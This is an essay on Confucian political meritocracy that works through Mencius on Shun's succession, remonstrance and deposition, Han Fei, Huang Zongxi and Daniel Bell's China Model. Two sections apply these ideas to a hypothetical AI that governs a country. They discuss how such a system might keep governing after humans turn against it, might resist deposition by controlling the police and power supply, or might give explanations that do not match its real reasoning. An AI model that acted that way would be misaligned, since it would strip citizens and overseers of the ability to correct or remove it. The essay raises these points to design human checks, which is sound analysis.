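# Confucian Political Meritocracy as a Model for Governance by AI

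## What Confucian political meritocracy claims

Confucian political meritocracy holds that people should be chosen to govern for their superior ability and virtue, and that they keep their authority only by serving the people. It goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), his follower Mencius (about 380–300 BCE), and the long practice of imperial China, where scholars ran the government under a hereditary emperor. In recent decades, several philosophers have revived it as an alternative or a corrective to liberal democracy. Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who made his career in China, proposes elections at the local level, experiments at the middle levels of government, and leaders selected on merit at the top. Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, wants liberal democratic institutions based on a Confucian idea of the good rather than on individual rights or popular sovereignty.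 Tongdong Bai, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a hybrid regime in which an elected chamber shares power with one selected on merit.

Political meritocracy means government by people selected for superior ability and virtue. It leaves room for popular election, but not as the only method of selection. The requirement of virtue separates it from most of what English speakers call meritocracy. *Reforming Elites the Confucian Way*, published in American Affairs, recounts that the Labour politician Michael Young coined the word in the 1950s as a term of abuse for a new elite that owed its place to academic performance and had little real concern for everyone else. A Confucian could agree with Young about that elite, because a clever official who is indifferent to others lacks the virtue that the office requires.

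Rule by experts differs from Confucian meritocracy on the same point. Experts are entitled to decide because of what they know, and a central banker who feels nothing for the unemployed may still be a good central banker. Han Fei, a Chinese theorist of the third century BCE, defended something like this view. He wanted officials with task-specific talents and thought that bringing morality into government was dangerous.

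The contrast with hereditary rule is less sharp. Under the emperors, officials qualified by examination, but the throne passed by inheritance. Mencius accepted, with conditions, a hereditary ruler served by ministers chosen on merit.

### Elevating the worthy

The idea of political meritocracy took hold in the Warring States era (453–221 BCE), when regional states fought over what had been the Zhou kingdom. In his translation of the *Mencius*, Eno (2016) ties it to a change in warfare. Mass infantry armies replaced the aristocrats in chariots who had once done most of the fighting, and rulers came to need strategists, tax experts and diplomats more than men of noble birth. Commoners with the right skills rose at court, and merit began to compete with birth as a basis for office.

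The slogan for this, "elevating the worthy" (*shang xian*), was also one of the ten core doctrines of the Mohists, a school that opposed the Confucians on almost everything, as Joo and Song (2026) point out in *Confucianism and Meritocracy*. The Mohist essay on the subject, excerpted in San José State University's *Lecture 22 Chinese Political Philosophy Reading*, is very practical. In its account, the old rulers promoted even an artisan from the shops if he had ability. They gave him a title, a generous stipend and the power to enforce his orders so that government would succeed, not to reward his worth.

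There was no agreement on what counted as worth. Joo and Song retell the story of a retainer who saved Lord Mengchang's life with his one talent, crowing like a rooster. The *Laozi*, a founding text of Daoism, advises against exalting the worthy at all, so that people will stop competing. For the Mohists, the worthy were those who benefited the people, whatever their motives or inner cultivation.

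The Confucians answered that worth is a matter of character. Asked what a government needs, Confucius named food, arms and the people's trust, and said that trust was the last to give up. Joo and Song conclude that for Confucians ethical character, not usefulness, justifies authority. That seems a little too strong, because Mencius also cares about results. In passages 2A4 and 2A5 (numbered by book, half and passage), he wants worthy men in high position and able men in office, and he specifies policies such as no tolls on travellers and no tax on the crops of farmers who already owe labour on the ruler's land. The Confucians added that ability alone qualifies nobody. Xunzi, a Confucian of the century after Mencius, reasoned that laws cannot apply themselves and that a skill is useful only when someone of good character directs it.

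### Humaneness and the people as root

The chief virtue is *ren*, humaneness, which begins in care for those close to us and extends outwards. Mencius traced it to a feeling he thought everyone shares. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and distress, before any thought of pleasing the parents or winning praise from the neighbours. Eno notes that this is a claim about what people would feel, not what they would do. Mencius treats the feeling as a seed, and says that someone who cultivates it can protect the whole realm, while someone who neglects it cannot even look after his own parents.

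A *junzi*, or exemplary person, is someone who has formed his character through long self-cultivation of this kind. He still makes mistakes. Mencius compares the errors of the *junzi* of old to eclipses, because everyone saw them and everyone admired him again once he had corrected them. Mencius complains that the rulers of his own day made excuses instead.

*Minben*, "the people as root", is the doctrine that government exists for the people's welfare. Someone can accept *minben* and still deny that the people should govern. The Mandate of Heaven makes serving the people's welfare a condition of office. Heaven (*Tian*), the highest moral power in early Chinese thought, grants the right to rule, and a ruler who fails the people loses it. In an extreme case, others may then depose him.

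### Another man's herd

In passage 2B4, Mencius shows what the duty demands of an ordinary official. Visiting Pinglu, a city in the state of Qi, he asked its governor, Kong Juxin, what he would do with a spearman who left his place in the ranks three times in one day. Kong said he would not wait for the third time. The penalty is death in James Legge's translation (Chinese Text Project, *Gong Sun Chou II*) and dismissal in Eno's. Mencius replied that Kong had left his own place many times. In famine years the old and weak of his district had died in ditches, and thousands of the able-bodied had scattered.

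Kong said that he did not have the power to deal with this. Mencius then asked him about a man who takes charge of another man's cattle and sheep and has to find pasture and fodder for them. If he finds none, does he return the animals to their owner, or does he stand by and watch them die? Kong admitted that he was at fault. Mencius later told the story to the king of Qi, who said that he himself was at fault.

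Kong's excuse may well have been true, and Mencius does not dispute it. He argues that an official who lacks the power to feed people might be excused for failing to do so, but that he should resign if he cannot fulfil the purpose of his office.

The comparison is also awkward because it makes the people the herd and someone else the owner. Kong received his charge from the king and would return it to the king; in the comparison, the people can no more dismiss him than cattle can dismiss a herdsman. The official must therefore work for the people's benefit, but he answers to the king, and when the king takes the blame, no one on earth is above him to hold him to account.

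### How Shun came to the throne

Mencius discusses the top of the hierarchy in passage 5A5 (full text in the Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I*). The usual story about the legendary sage-kings Yao and Shun is that Yao passed over his own son and gave the empire to Shun, a farmer of great virtue. When Mencius's disciple Wan Zhang asks whether this is true, Mencius says no, because a sovereign cannot give the empire to anyone.

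Mencius says that Heaven gave Shun the empire. When Wan Zhang asks whether Heaven issued instructions, Mencius replies that Heaven does not speak, but showed its will through Shun's conduct and his handling of affairs. A sovereign can present a man to Heaven but cannot make Heaven accept him, just as a great officer can recommend a man to his prince but cannot make the prince appoint him.

Yao presented Shun to Heaven and to the people. He had Shun preside at the sacrifices, and the spirits were pleased, which meant that Heaven accepted him. He also put Shun in charge of affairs, which went well, and the people were at peace, which meant that they accepted him too. This lasted 28 years. When Yao died, Shun observed the three years of mourning and then withdrew to the south to make way for Yao's son. The princes came to Shun's court anyway, people brought their lawsuits to him, and singers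 sang about him instead of the son. Shun took the throne only after this. Mencius says it would have been usurpation if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and put pressure on the son.

Mencius applied the same rule to his own time. Around 314 BCE the ruler of Yan, a state north of Qi, abdicated in favour of his chief minister, and a civil war followed. In 2B8 Mencius says that the ruler had no authority to give Yan away and the minister had none to receive it, so the transfer was invalid even though both agreed to it.

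In the Shun story, four things must happen before a candidate becomes ruler. A sitting ruler nominates him, he does the work of governing for a long time while someone else still holds the throne, the work goes well, and he then steps back and people come to him when they could have gone elsewhere. Without that last step, Shun's twenty-eight years of excellent administration would not have entitled him to take the throne.

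In passage 5A6, Shun's minister Yu served for 17 years and stepped back in the same way, and the people followed him. Yu's minister Yi served for only seven. When he stepped back, the people went to Yu's son Qi, saying that he was the son of their ruler. Mencius accepts their choice, saying that Qi was a worthy man and that Yi had not benefited the people for long enough. He adds that a commoner needs both the virtue of a Shun and a sovereign's recommendation to become ruler, which is why Confucius never ruled. Where the throne is hereditary, Heaven removes only a ruler as bad as the tyrants who ended the first two dynasties, so a candidate cannot replace the incumbent just by being better than him.

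The passage fits two readings of how much power this gives the people. Eno remarks that Mencius in effect dissolves Heaven into the will and action of the people. The text supports him, since Mencius says outright that the people gave Shun the throne and quotes an old document in which Heaven sees and hears as the people do. On a more cautious reading, the people's contentment shows that Heaven has approved a ruler, much as a good harvest might, but the people authorise nothing. The passage mentions no vote, no fixed term, and no procedure for a people who change their minds. On either reading, though, a candidate fails if the people do not come to him, whatever his record.

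Yao and Shun are figures of legend, and Joo and Song report that recently excavated texts contain many versions of the succession story, a number of them far from Confucian ethics. Mencius told his version to argue what a legitimate transfer of power would have to look like.

### Selection and sanction

Shun's long trial is a way of finding the right person before handing over power. An alternative is to hand over power and keep the means to punish or remove whoever holds it. In political science terms, a principal (such as a voter) relies on an agent (such as a representative) to act for her. Mansbridge (2009), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, distinguishes accountability by sanction, which secures good conduct through the power to punish or remove the agent, from accountability by selection, which does so by choosing an agent who already wants to act well. Defenders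 of accountability by sanction assume that the agent would otherwise act differently.

In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, Mansbridge (2005) argues that selection works only under two conditions. The agent must already want, for reasons of its own, to act much as the principal would wish. The principal must also have good information about those reasons, or about a pattern of past action that reveals them. When both conditions hold, it takes less effort to choose carefully and then leave the agent mostly alone. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, the working paper behind the 2009 article, adds that selection is efficient where agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. People who govern a country generally work under these conditions.

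She also argues that tight control can damage good agents. In one experiment, people solved puzzles over three sessions, and the experimenter paid some of them in the second. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, those who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than those who had not, because the payment had driven out their interest. This finding is about human motivation and may not apply to machines.

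Early Confucians lean heavily towards selection. In Mencius's story, choosing Shun takes 28 years, and Mencius says nothing about how to supervise him afterwards. Mansbridge, however, is writing about elected representatives and would keep elections, so she is not defending rule by the wise. She holds that the two kinds of motivation are always mixed in practice. She also separates her model from the older idea of the representative as a trustee who knows better than the people he serves, and Confucian meritocracy looks closer to that older idea.

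### The AI candidate

Suppose an AI system has governed a province of ten million people for ten years, with better results than human governors. It says that it aims to serve the people's welfare, but they cannot inspect its motives. Should it now govern the country?

This report calls this system the AI candidate. A Mohist could fairly easily judge the candidate worthy if worth means producing benefits, whatever the motive. Mencius wrote nothing about machines, so we have to infer his view, but he would probably be less willing to call it worthy.

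The candidate's ten years of service fall between Yi's seven, which were too few, and Yu's 17, which were enough, and Mencius gives no threshold. Its record comes from one province, whereas Shun helped govern the whole realm under Yao's supervision. It could not nominate itself, and better results alone would not entitle it to displace a tolerable human government. It would also have to step back and let people take their lawsuits elsewhere, so the province would still need human officials able to hear them. If ten years of machine government had left no such officials, the people's continued reliance on the candidate would not count as the acceptance that Shun received.

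The candidate's virtue is harder to establish. Its own declaration counts for little, since Mencius judges character by conduct over a long period, as Mansbridge's second condition also allows. But Mencius believed that every human being has the seeds of *ren*, which would explain why a man governs kindly for 28 years. Nobody can be sure that the AI candidate has those seeds, so its ten-year record is strong evidence that it can govern well but much weaker evidence that it cares about the people it governs.

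## Remonstrance, deposition and law as checks on a ruler

Even a ruler chosen as carefully as Shun might govern badly. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Confucius, competition and modern China’s misuse of meritocracy*, the journalist Eleanor Olcott argues that present-day meritocrats concentrate on how to select leaders, when the more basic question is how to keep leaders working for the public once they have power. The older tradition addressed this question by giving ministers a duty to criticise a bad ruler and allowing some of them to remove him. In the seventeenth century the scholar Huang Zongxi added laws and schools to these checks, partly because he had seen what happened to ministers who relied on criticism alone.

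### Killing a mere fellow

In passage 1B6, Mencius asks King Xuan of Qi what a man should do about a friend who promised to look after his wife and children but let them go cold and hungry. The king says the man should drop the friend. Mencius then asks about an officer who cannot keep order among his men, and the king says to dismiss him. When Mencius asks what should be done if there is disorder throughout the state, the king turns to his courtiers and changes the subject.

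In 1B8 the king himself asks whether a subject may kill his lord. His question concerns Tang, who banished Jie, the last ruler of the Xia dynasty, and King Wu, who killed Zhou, the last ruler of the Shang. Tang and Wu were vassals of the men they overthrew, and Confucians revered them both. Mencius replies that a man who ruins humaneness and rightness is a mere fellow. He says he has heard of the execution of the fellow Zhou, but not of the killing of a ruler.

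The argument is that "ruler" names an office with duties, so a man who destroys what the office exists to protect no longer holds it, and the ban on killing rulers does not cover him. But anyone with an army can declare the king a mere fellow. Xunzi offers a more factual test in the Chinese Text Project's *正論*, a chapter of the *Xunzi* on correct judgements. A king has already lost the realm, even if he is still on the throne, when the people hate him, the lords desert him and nobody carries out his orders. On this account Tang and Wu did not seize the realm, because it had gone over to them.

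Later emperors found the topic uncomfortable. Emperor Jing of the Han dynasty (reigned 157–141 BCE) heard two scholars argue about whether Tang and Wu had been right to overthrow their rulers. One said that a worn hat still belongs on the head and new shoes still belong on the feet, so a bad ruler is still the ruler. The other asked whether the founder of the Han had been wrong, then, to overthrow the previous dynasty. The emperor answered that a man can know about meat without having eaten horse liver, which people believed to be poisonous. After that, scholars avoided the question.

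### Which ministers may depose a ruler

Mencius is more specific in 5B9, where King Xuan asks him about ministers. He answers that ministers from the ruler's own family should remonstrate with him, that is, tell him openly that he is wrong, when he makes a grave error. If he keeps repeating it and will not listen, they depose him. The king's face changes colour, and Mencius says that he could only answer honestly. He then says that ministers from other families also remonstrate when the ruler errs, but leave if he persists and will not listen.

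Mencius does not explain why only relatives may depose a ruler. A likely reason is that they can put another family member on the throne without ending the dynasty, whereas an outsider who did the same would be hard to tell from a usurper.

*To Obey or Not to Obey?* (2016) interprets the ministers' position as a kind of contract, which any minister with dignity could end if he found that he could not do his duty or that the ruler did not want his advice. In Mencius's time resignation was a real sanction, because rival states competed for able men. It was much weaker after 221 BCE, when one empire replaced the rival states and a minister who resigned had no other court to go to.

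### Whether the people may rebel

Mencius says which ministers may depose a ruler, but he is less clear about whether anyone else may. Lo (2020), in *The Right of Self-Defense in Confucianism*, treats it as common knowledge that Mencius detested oppressive rulers enough to approve of revolution and tyrannicide. Other scholars, including Tu Wei-ming and Cheng Chung-ying, attribute to him the view that the people have a right to rebel.

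Tiwald (2008), in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?*, argues that this goes too far. He agrees that Mencius lets someone overthrow a tyrant, but asks who gets to decide. For a popular right of rebellion, he requires only that the people's own judgement about when and how to rebel play a significant part in making the rebellion legitimate. He finds that Mencius does not allow even this.

His best evidence comes from the war that followed the abdication in Yan. An adviser from Qi asked Mencius whether it was all right to attack Yan. Mencius said yes, and Qi attacked. Mencius explained afterwards (2B8) that if the adviser had asked *who* might attack Yan, he would have answered that only "Heaven's Delegated Official" could. He compared this to the case of a murderer, who may deserve to die but whom only the marshal may execute.

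To become Heaven's Delegated Official, a man must govern so well that even people in neighbouring states look up to him as a parent (2A5). Tiwald points out that only someone who already governs a territory can earn that kind of love, so a commoner cannot pass the test, however virtuous he is. If a tyrant's realm contains a sage but no good prince is at hand, everyone, including the sage, has to endure the tyranny.

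Tiwald also argues that when a rebellion is legitimate, the people provide information about the rulers but don't decide whether one should be deposed. Mencius looks at where they farm, which roads they travel and whose praises they sing. They make these choices because life is better under one ruler than another, and they need not have any opinion about whether the worse ruler should fall. Tiwald compares this to a mother who learns something useful by asking her children about their teachers but still decides about the school herself.

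The hardest passage for him is 1B7, which seems to show respect for the people's political judgement. Mencius tells the king to dismiss a minister only when all the people say that the man is unworthy and the king has then investigated and seen it for himself. The people therefore advise the king, who makes the decision.

Mencius does let the people withhold their help. After a border war, the Duke of Zou complained that 33 of his officers had died and not one commoner had tried to save them (1B12). Mencius replied that during the famine those officers had let the people starve while the granaries were full. He said the people were now treating the officers as the officers had treated them, and the duke should not blame the people for it.

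Tiwald thinks this division of labour has advantages. A government can fool people about its courage or its moral convictions, but seldom about whether they are safe and fed. A would-be liberator must also have already earned the people's love, and may not act on a guess that they would come to love him. The invasion of Yan shows why this restriction is needed. The people of Yan met the army of Qi with baskets of food, and the army then killed their elders, bound their young men and destroyed their ancestral temples. Mencius told the king to free the captives, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler and withdraw (1B11).

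In *Shuwu's Tragedy*, Tao (2026) reports that a range of scholars now support Tiwald's reading, and tests it on a case from 632 BCE. Shuwu, a prince of the state of Wey, governed in place of his elder brother, Duke Cheng, who had fled. He settled a conflict with the powerful state of Jin and was about to return the throne when the duke murdered him. A minister, Yuan Xuan, escaped and accused the duke before the ruler of Jin, and more killings followed at the court of Wey. Tao finds that later Confucian commentaries on the case support Tiwald, but also that the case raises the question of whether a minister should put justice or order first if punishing a tyrant brings more bloodshed.

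Jin (2021), in *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy*, uses the same classical texts to defend elections. Jin accepts that these texts are heavily elitist, but argues that Mencius's idea of popular approval, together with Confucian respect for ordinary people's dispositions, justifies letting citizens choose who governs them. Tiwald seems right about what Mencius wrote, but that does not refute Jin, who is asking what a Confucian should support today. Tiwald himself leaves room for a view like Jin's in *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利*, an essay on Confucian rights as a "fallback apparatus". He repeats there that resistance belonged mainly to great nobles such as Tang and Wu, but adds that a Confucian state may find that recognising the people's claims in its institutions is the most effective way to achieve social harmony.

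### Remonstrance and the censors

Deposition was for extreme cases, and remonstrance was supposed to make it unnecessary. Confucius told a disciple to serve his ruler by not deceiving him and by opposing him to his face. Xunzi went further and praised ministers who banded together to force a ruler to change course, on the principle that one should follow the Way (the right course of conduct and government) rather than the ruler.

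Mencius's conversation with King Xuan about an ox (1A7) illustrates how remonstrance was meant to work. The king had seen men leading an ox to slaughter for the consecration of a bell. He could not bear its distress and told them to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy, but Mencius told him the choice was a sign of humaneness, since he had seen the ox and not the sheep. Mencius then asked why a king whose kindness reached an ox did nothing for his people, and concluded that he was able to help them but unwilling. Mencius was trying to extend a feeling the king already had to the people he governed.

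Under the emperors, criticism also became an official job. Censors watched the rest of the bureaucracy, while separate remonstrance officials criticised the emperor. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), these functions had largely merged. About 110 investigating censors toured the provinces and the capital's offices. Despite their low rank, they could impeach any official and write directly to the emperor about his own conduct. Another group, the supervising secretaries, could send back edicts they thought mistaken.

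The emperor's critics had little protection beyond custom. An emperor who punished an honest critic looked like a tyrant to the educated public and later historians, and some emperors cared about that. But the emperor appointed the censors and could demote them, have them flogged at court or have them killed.

The Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming, gave way to remonstrance over Mencius but still decided what the next generation of critics would read. He objected to a passage (4B3) warning that if a ruler treats his ministers like dirt, they will regard him as a robber and an enemy. He ordered Mencius removed from the temple of Confucius and forbade anyone to remonstrate about it. A minister named Qian Tang did so anyway, saying that it would be an honour to die for Mencius. The emperor spared him and soon restored Mencius to the temple. In 1394, however, a court scholar acting on the emperor's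 orders produced an abridged *Mencius* for students that left out 85 passages, including those on deposing rulers.

### Han Fei's objection

Han Fei wrote that rulers as good as Yao and Shun, or as bad as Jie and Zhou, appear about once in a thousand generations, and that nearly all rulers are mediocre. He argued that a state that relies on virtue will have a thousand generations of disorder for each one of good order. If it relies instead on law and the power of the throne, a mediocre ruler can keep order, and only a Jie or a Zhou will ruin it. He compared waiting for a Yao to telling a starving man to hold out for fine grain and meat. He also compared government to a relay in which fresh horses every fifty *li* (about twenty kilometres) let average drivers cover a great distance in a day, so nobody needs to wait for a legendary charioteer.

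Han Fei's laws work through reward and punishment, which he called the two handles. He thought that people's desires hardly change, so a ruler should set up incentives that lead self-interested people to do what the state needs. The ruler should also compare what officials propose with what they achieve, and stop them from acting outside their posts. This is a very pure form of accountability by sanction, and it led Han Fei to dismiss Bo Yi and Shu Qi, two brothers famous for starving to death on a mountain rather than compromise their principles. Confucians admired them, but Han Fei called such men useless subjects because neither reward nor punishment could move them.

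Han Fei's scheme restrains everyone in the state except the ruler, who can do the most damage. He argues at length that a ruler's laws should suit human nature, but whatever the ruler issues is law, and nobody has the job of enforcing it against him.

### Huang Zongxi on law and schools

Huang Zongxi (1610–1695) knew how dangerous remonstrance could be. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior official of the Censorate, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor had the accusation read aloud by another eunuch, an ally of Wei's, who left out the most damaging parts. The emperor therefore never weighed the full criticism. Yang died under torture in prison the next year. Huang's father, a censor who had also opposed Wei, died in prison in 1626.

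Huang wrote *Waiting for the Dawn* in the early 1660s, after the Ming had fallen. He reversed Xunzi's view that laws depend on good men, arguing that laws that create order must come before men who do. He held that the early kings had made laws for the benefit of everyone, while later dynasties had made theirs to keep the empire in one family. He called these later laws "unlawful laws". Each new one guarded against some threat to the family, and together they restricted what good officials could do. Huang agreed with Han Fei that a state cannot count on having good rulers, but denied that a ruler's command is law merely because the ruler issued it.

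Huang wanted schools to judge government policy. He wrote that the emperor should decide what is right and wrong together with the schools, not alone. On the first day of each month, the emperor would go to the Imperial College with his chief minister and the censors. The head of the College, a scholar equal in standing to the chief minister, would lecture while the emperor sat among the students. The head was to criticize any faults in the government without holding back. Local magistrates would attend similar meetings twice a month. The schools could correct the magistrates' small mistakes and, for serious ones, beat a drum and announce them to the public. Local scholars, not the court, would choose the heads of the local schools.

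Huang's design is better than the Censorate because the criticism happens on a fixed date, in front of witnesses, and no eunuch stands between the critic and the emperor. But Huang keeps the hereditary throne and sets no penalty for an emperor who listens every month and changes nothing.

Jiang Qing, a contemporary Confucian whose *A Confucian Constitutional Order* (2013) Jin lists among the meritocratic works, proposes an Academy of Confucian scholars to supervise the whole state. It would examine candidates for office and keep a record of how leaders behave. It could also recall senior leaders who fail badly in their duties, whereas Huang's schools could only shame a ruler. But the Academy's scholars would judge everyone else by a doctrine that they themselves officially interpret, and it is not clear who would correct them.

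### Building the checks for a machine

Deposition and law could in principle check the AI candidate because, unlike remonstrance as Mencius practised it, they don't depend on what goes on inside the ruler. Huang's schools depend on what citizens can understand.

Some parts of remonstrance would be easier with a machine. Engineers could give every citizen a way to file an objection, require the candidate to answer, and publish the objection and the answer. The candidate would not flog anyone in anger. If a critic told it that a bridge was unsafe or a famine report was false, it could change its plan, perhaps faster than an emperor would. Yang Lian's case is a reason to send objections through a channel that neither the candidate nor its operators can filter.

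Remonstrance becomes difficult when the criticism is about the candidate's aims. Mencius could appeal to King Xuan's pity for the ox because he was sure the king felt it. If the candidate does not care about the people, a critic has no such feeling to extend, and the candidate will judge the objection by the aims being criticized. It may also lack an emperor's fear of how historians will describe him. Its engineers could retrain it, but that check depends on their power over the candidate, whereas remonstrance depends on the candidate's willingness to listen.

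To depose the candidate, humans would need physical control of the machines it runs on and enough working institutions to govern without it. A legal right to switch it off would be of little use if it also ran the police and the power supply. Human tyrants need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, and in Xunzi's account a king has lost the realm once such people stop obeying. The candidate may not need them, since a system that moves money and issues permits by itself could go on governing after everyone had turned against it. Its designers would therefore have to build in the dependence on human cooperation that a king already has.

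They would also have to decide who fills the role of the ruler's relatives in 5B9. The company that built the candidate is the nearest equivalent, since it could install a successor. But a company that can replace the ruler at will is arguably the real ruler. It would be safer to give the power to a body that neither the company nor the candidate appoints. Removing a machine should involve less bloodshed than removing a king, and officials could reinstate it if they had made a mistake.

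Law raises a different problem, because Han Fei's objection to relying on good rulers applies only partly to an AI candidate. He thought good rulers were too rare to plan for, but a good machine does not die and its owners can copy it. If the candidate really were as good as the sage-king Yao, every province could have one. But copying also makes misjudging the candidate much worse. Han Fei expected most of the different rulers over a thousand generations to be tolerable, whereas a thousand copies of one system may all share the same fault.

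Legal limits on the candidate would need courts and enforcers that it does not control. If it drafted, interpreted and applied the law, it would be in the position of Han Fei's monarch. Punishment is also unlikely to deter it as it deters an official, since nobody knows whether a machine minds a fine or a prison sentence. In this it resembles Bo Yi and Shu Qi, whom neither of the two handles could influence. The law would therefore have to block forbidden actions in advance, for instance by requiring a human signature before any money leaves the treasury.

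The candidate could easily hold Huang's monthly meeting, presenting its decisions to an assembly and answering questions for as long as anyone had them. But Huang could assume that the emperor and the scholars had studied the same classics, so the scholars could follow the emperor's reasons and tell when they were bad. Citizens might not be able to follow a budget the candidate had based on millions of records, or check whether its explanation matched how it had reached the decision. The schools would need their own data and their own analysts, trained by someone other than the candidate. If the candidate also wrote the textbooks, it would have the power that the Hongwu Emperor used when he had 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*.

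## Daniel Bell's China Model

Unlike Huang Zongxi, who designed schools to criticise a hereditary emperor, Daniel Bell starts from a state that already selects its leaders over long careers. He asks how it could select them better and what else it needs. He published *The China Model* in 2015, while teaching at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trains many of China's political leaders. According to Tongdong Bai's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bell's earlier writing on meritocracy drew mostly on Confucian philosophy, and he turned to actual politics when he noticed that the Chinese Communist Party was recruiting more and more of his best students.

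Bell calls his three-level ideal "vertical democratic meritocracy". In *Assessing China's Political System*, Bell (2017) explains that he takes an ideal that he thinks most people in China already hold, develops it into a consistent theory, and uses the theory to criticise what the government does. He therefore does not recommend this model to Italy or Canada, where people believe in elections. He thinks it suits China because the country is huge, people there have debated meritocracy for more than two thousand years, the government has been reformed along meritocratic lines for decades, and citizens support the idea in surveys.

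### The case against one person, one vote

Bell (2018), in *Introduction to The China Model*, sets aside some philosophers' argument that the vote is valuable in itself, whatever kind of government it produces, partly because surveys show that people in East Asia value democracy mainly for its results. He then asks whether electing a country's top leaders gives good results, and describes four "tyrannies" that elections can produce. For each, he offers a theoretical remedy and an existing system that he thinks does better.

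| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy in theory | Existing alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyranny of the majority | Irrational or selfish voters oppress minorities and choose bad policies | Examinations of voters' competence | Singapore's meritocracy |
| Tyranny of the minority | Small rich groups block reforms or lobby for their own interests | A citizen body that excludes wealthy elites | China's political system |
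| Tyranny of the voting community | Voters put themselves ahead of foreigners and future generations | An office that represents future generations | A Singaporean president who can veto policies that harm them |
| Tyranny of competitive individualists | Elections make social conflict worse | Decisions by consensus | China's political system |

Bai reports that Bell answers the defense of elections as a fair procedure by asking why we don't just flip a coin, which is also fair. Nobody would choose a president that way, so we must care about results.

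The point about foreigners and future generations seems the strongest, because better-informed voters would not solve the problem. But these people have no vote in a one-party state either. They depend on the leaders' virtue, and nationalism, which Bell himself lists among the Chinese government's sources of legitimacy, does not encourage leaders to put foreigners first.

Bell assumes that good rulers are better than bad ones, that one-party rule in China is not about to collapse, and that its meritocratic side is partly good and could improve. He does not claim that meritocracies always outperform democracies. In China-US Focus, he says his aim is to "desacralize" one person, one vote.

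The political scientist Andrew Nathan thinks Bell's comparison is unfair. In ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, he says Bell treats the flaws of elections as built into democracy, but treats China's many flaws as failures to carry out a good design. He adds that the psychological research Bell uses against voters also applies to leaders, perhaps more so to unelected ones, who don't have public criticism to correct them. Bell answered in The National Interest's *Facts and Values* that the present system "still filters out the duds" and encourages long-term planning, and that elections at the top might wreck these advantages. This is a good answer if the system does filter out the duds, which is a factual question.

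### Ability, social skills and virtue

Bell wants leaders to have intellectual ability, social skills and virtue. Examinations can test intellectual ability, and he would like China's to test more directly for abilities that matter in politics. Social skills are harder to measure, so he looks for traits that tend to go with them, such as age and sex. This is why he wants more women in high office. Virtue, for him, is above all the wish to serve the public, and he thinks an official's colleagues are the best judges of it. *Author's Response* (Bell 2026) adds the capacity for hard work, which Bell came to appreciate as a dean at Shandong University and says he lacked.

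Bell once asked Li Yuanchao how China chooses its leaders. At the time, Li headed the party's Organization Department, which appoints and promotes officials. He described how the department had chosen its own secretary general. It had used nominations, written and oral examinations, and inspections of the candidates' performance and virtue. A committee of twelve ministers then made the decision, and eight had to agree.

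Bell told Li that the department should publish more about its procedures, and it has since done some of this, even staging mock interviews for foreign visitors. But outsiders still cannot find out why one official rises and an equally qualified one does not. When Bell raised this in Shanxi province in 2017, a department leader asked him whether professors open their hiring discussions to the public. Bell said they don't, and the leader replied that his department worked the same way. The leader added that the department picks its own staff partly for their ability to keep secrets.

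Bell concludes that any serious selection process requires some secrecy, and suggests releasing recordings of the leaders' deliberations after fifty years. The comparison with universities seems weak, because a rejected professor can apply elsewhere and a hiring committee does not govern anyone. Mansbridge's selection model also requires the principal to have good information about why the agent acts as it does. The Organization Department's files may be enough if the party is the principal, but if the people are, they have to rely on what the department tells them.

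### Why the vertical model

One way for a state to mix democracy and meritocracy is to give educated citizens extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, suggested. Bell rejects this because people with fewer votes would feel insulted, nobody has an objective way to decide who deserves extra votes, and politicians would do favours for those who had them.

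A country could also combine democracy with meritocracy in its central institutions, by pairing an elected chamber with one selected on merit. Bell once championed this horizontal model, but he now thinks the elected chamber would overshadow the other, because people who have a vote will side with the body they elected. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share much of China's Confucian heritage, and none of them adopted a chamber selected on merit. Bai, who defends a version of this model, answers that Bell's own system also needs a popular vote for its legitimacy. He asks why, if education can teach people to respect Bell's meritocracy, it can't teach them to respect a chamber selected on merit.

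Bell's vertical model assigns democracy and meritocracy to different levels of government. In a village, people know the candidates and understand the issues, and a mistake does limited damage. In the national government of a country as large as China, problems are complex and a mistake can affect the whole world. Bell therefore wants national leaders to have long experience and a good record at lower levels. In between, local governments try out policies, and the central government spreads those that work.

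According to Bai, Bell also believes this requires one-party rule, because nobody will spend decades preparing for high office if their preparation may be wasted after the next election. Bai disagrees, because he thinks politicians in training need a decent job while their party is out of power, and that the United States already provides this.

Bell has since relaxed the division between democracy at the bottom and meritocracy at the top. He had concluded from the research that village elections were improving, but he reports that his experience in Shandong made him doubt this. Vote-buying is so common there that the national campaign against corruption mostly ignores it. In *Vertical Democratic Meritocracy in China* (2018), he accepts some meritocracy at the bottom, such as moral education for villagers, and some democracy at the top, such as consultation and free speech. He rules out only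 competitive elections for the highest offices.

### Corruption, ossification and legitimacy

Bell admits that political meritocracy has three problems. Leaders may abuse their power, the hierarchy may ossify, and people outside it may see no reason to accept it.

Bell thinks corruption is more dangerous in a meritocracy than in a democracy. Voters can remove a corrupt politician and keep the system, but a government that justifies its rule by its officials' virtue loses that justification if they turn out to be corrupt. His remedies are independent supervisory institutions, higher salaries and better moral education. The Chinese government's anti-corruption campaign worked faster than he had expected, but it relied on fear and harsh punishment, which he identifies with the Legalists, the school of Han Fei. He expects this to work only for a while, and wants officials who would stay honest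 even when nobody was watching.

Bell describes abuse of power as a danger of rule by meritocratically selected leaders. Nathan replies that Bell misunderstands the cause, because abuse arises when no independent force in society can check leaders, however they gained power. Nathan seems right, because a better examination might produce fewer corrupt ministers but would give nobody the means to stop the ones who got through.

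A hierarchy ossifies when the same kind of people keep rising to the top and come to despise everyone else. Bell wants officials to speak humbly about themselves. He also wants the party to admit people from different social groups and to look for different kinds of merit as circumstances change. He approves of sending promising officials to poor rural areas for long periods, and he thinks China must narrow the gap between rich and poor because children of wealthy families have a better chance of reaching power.

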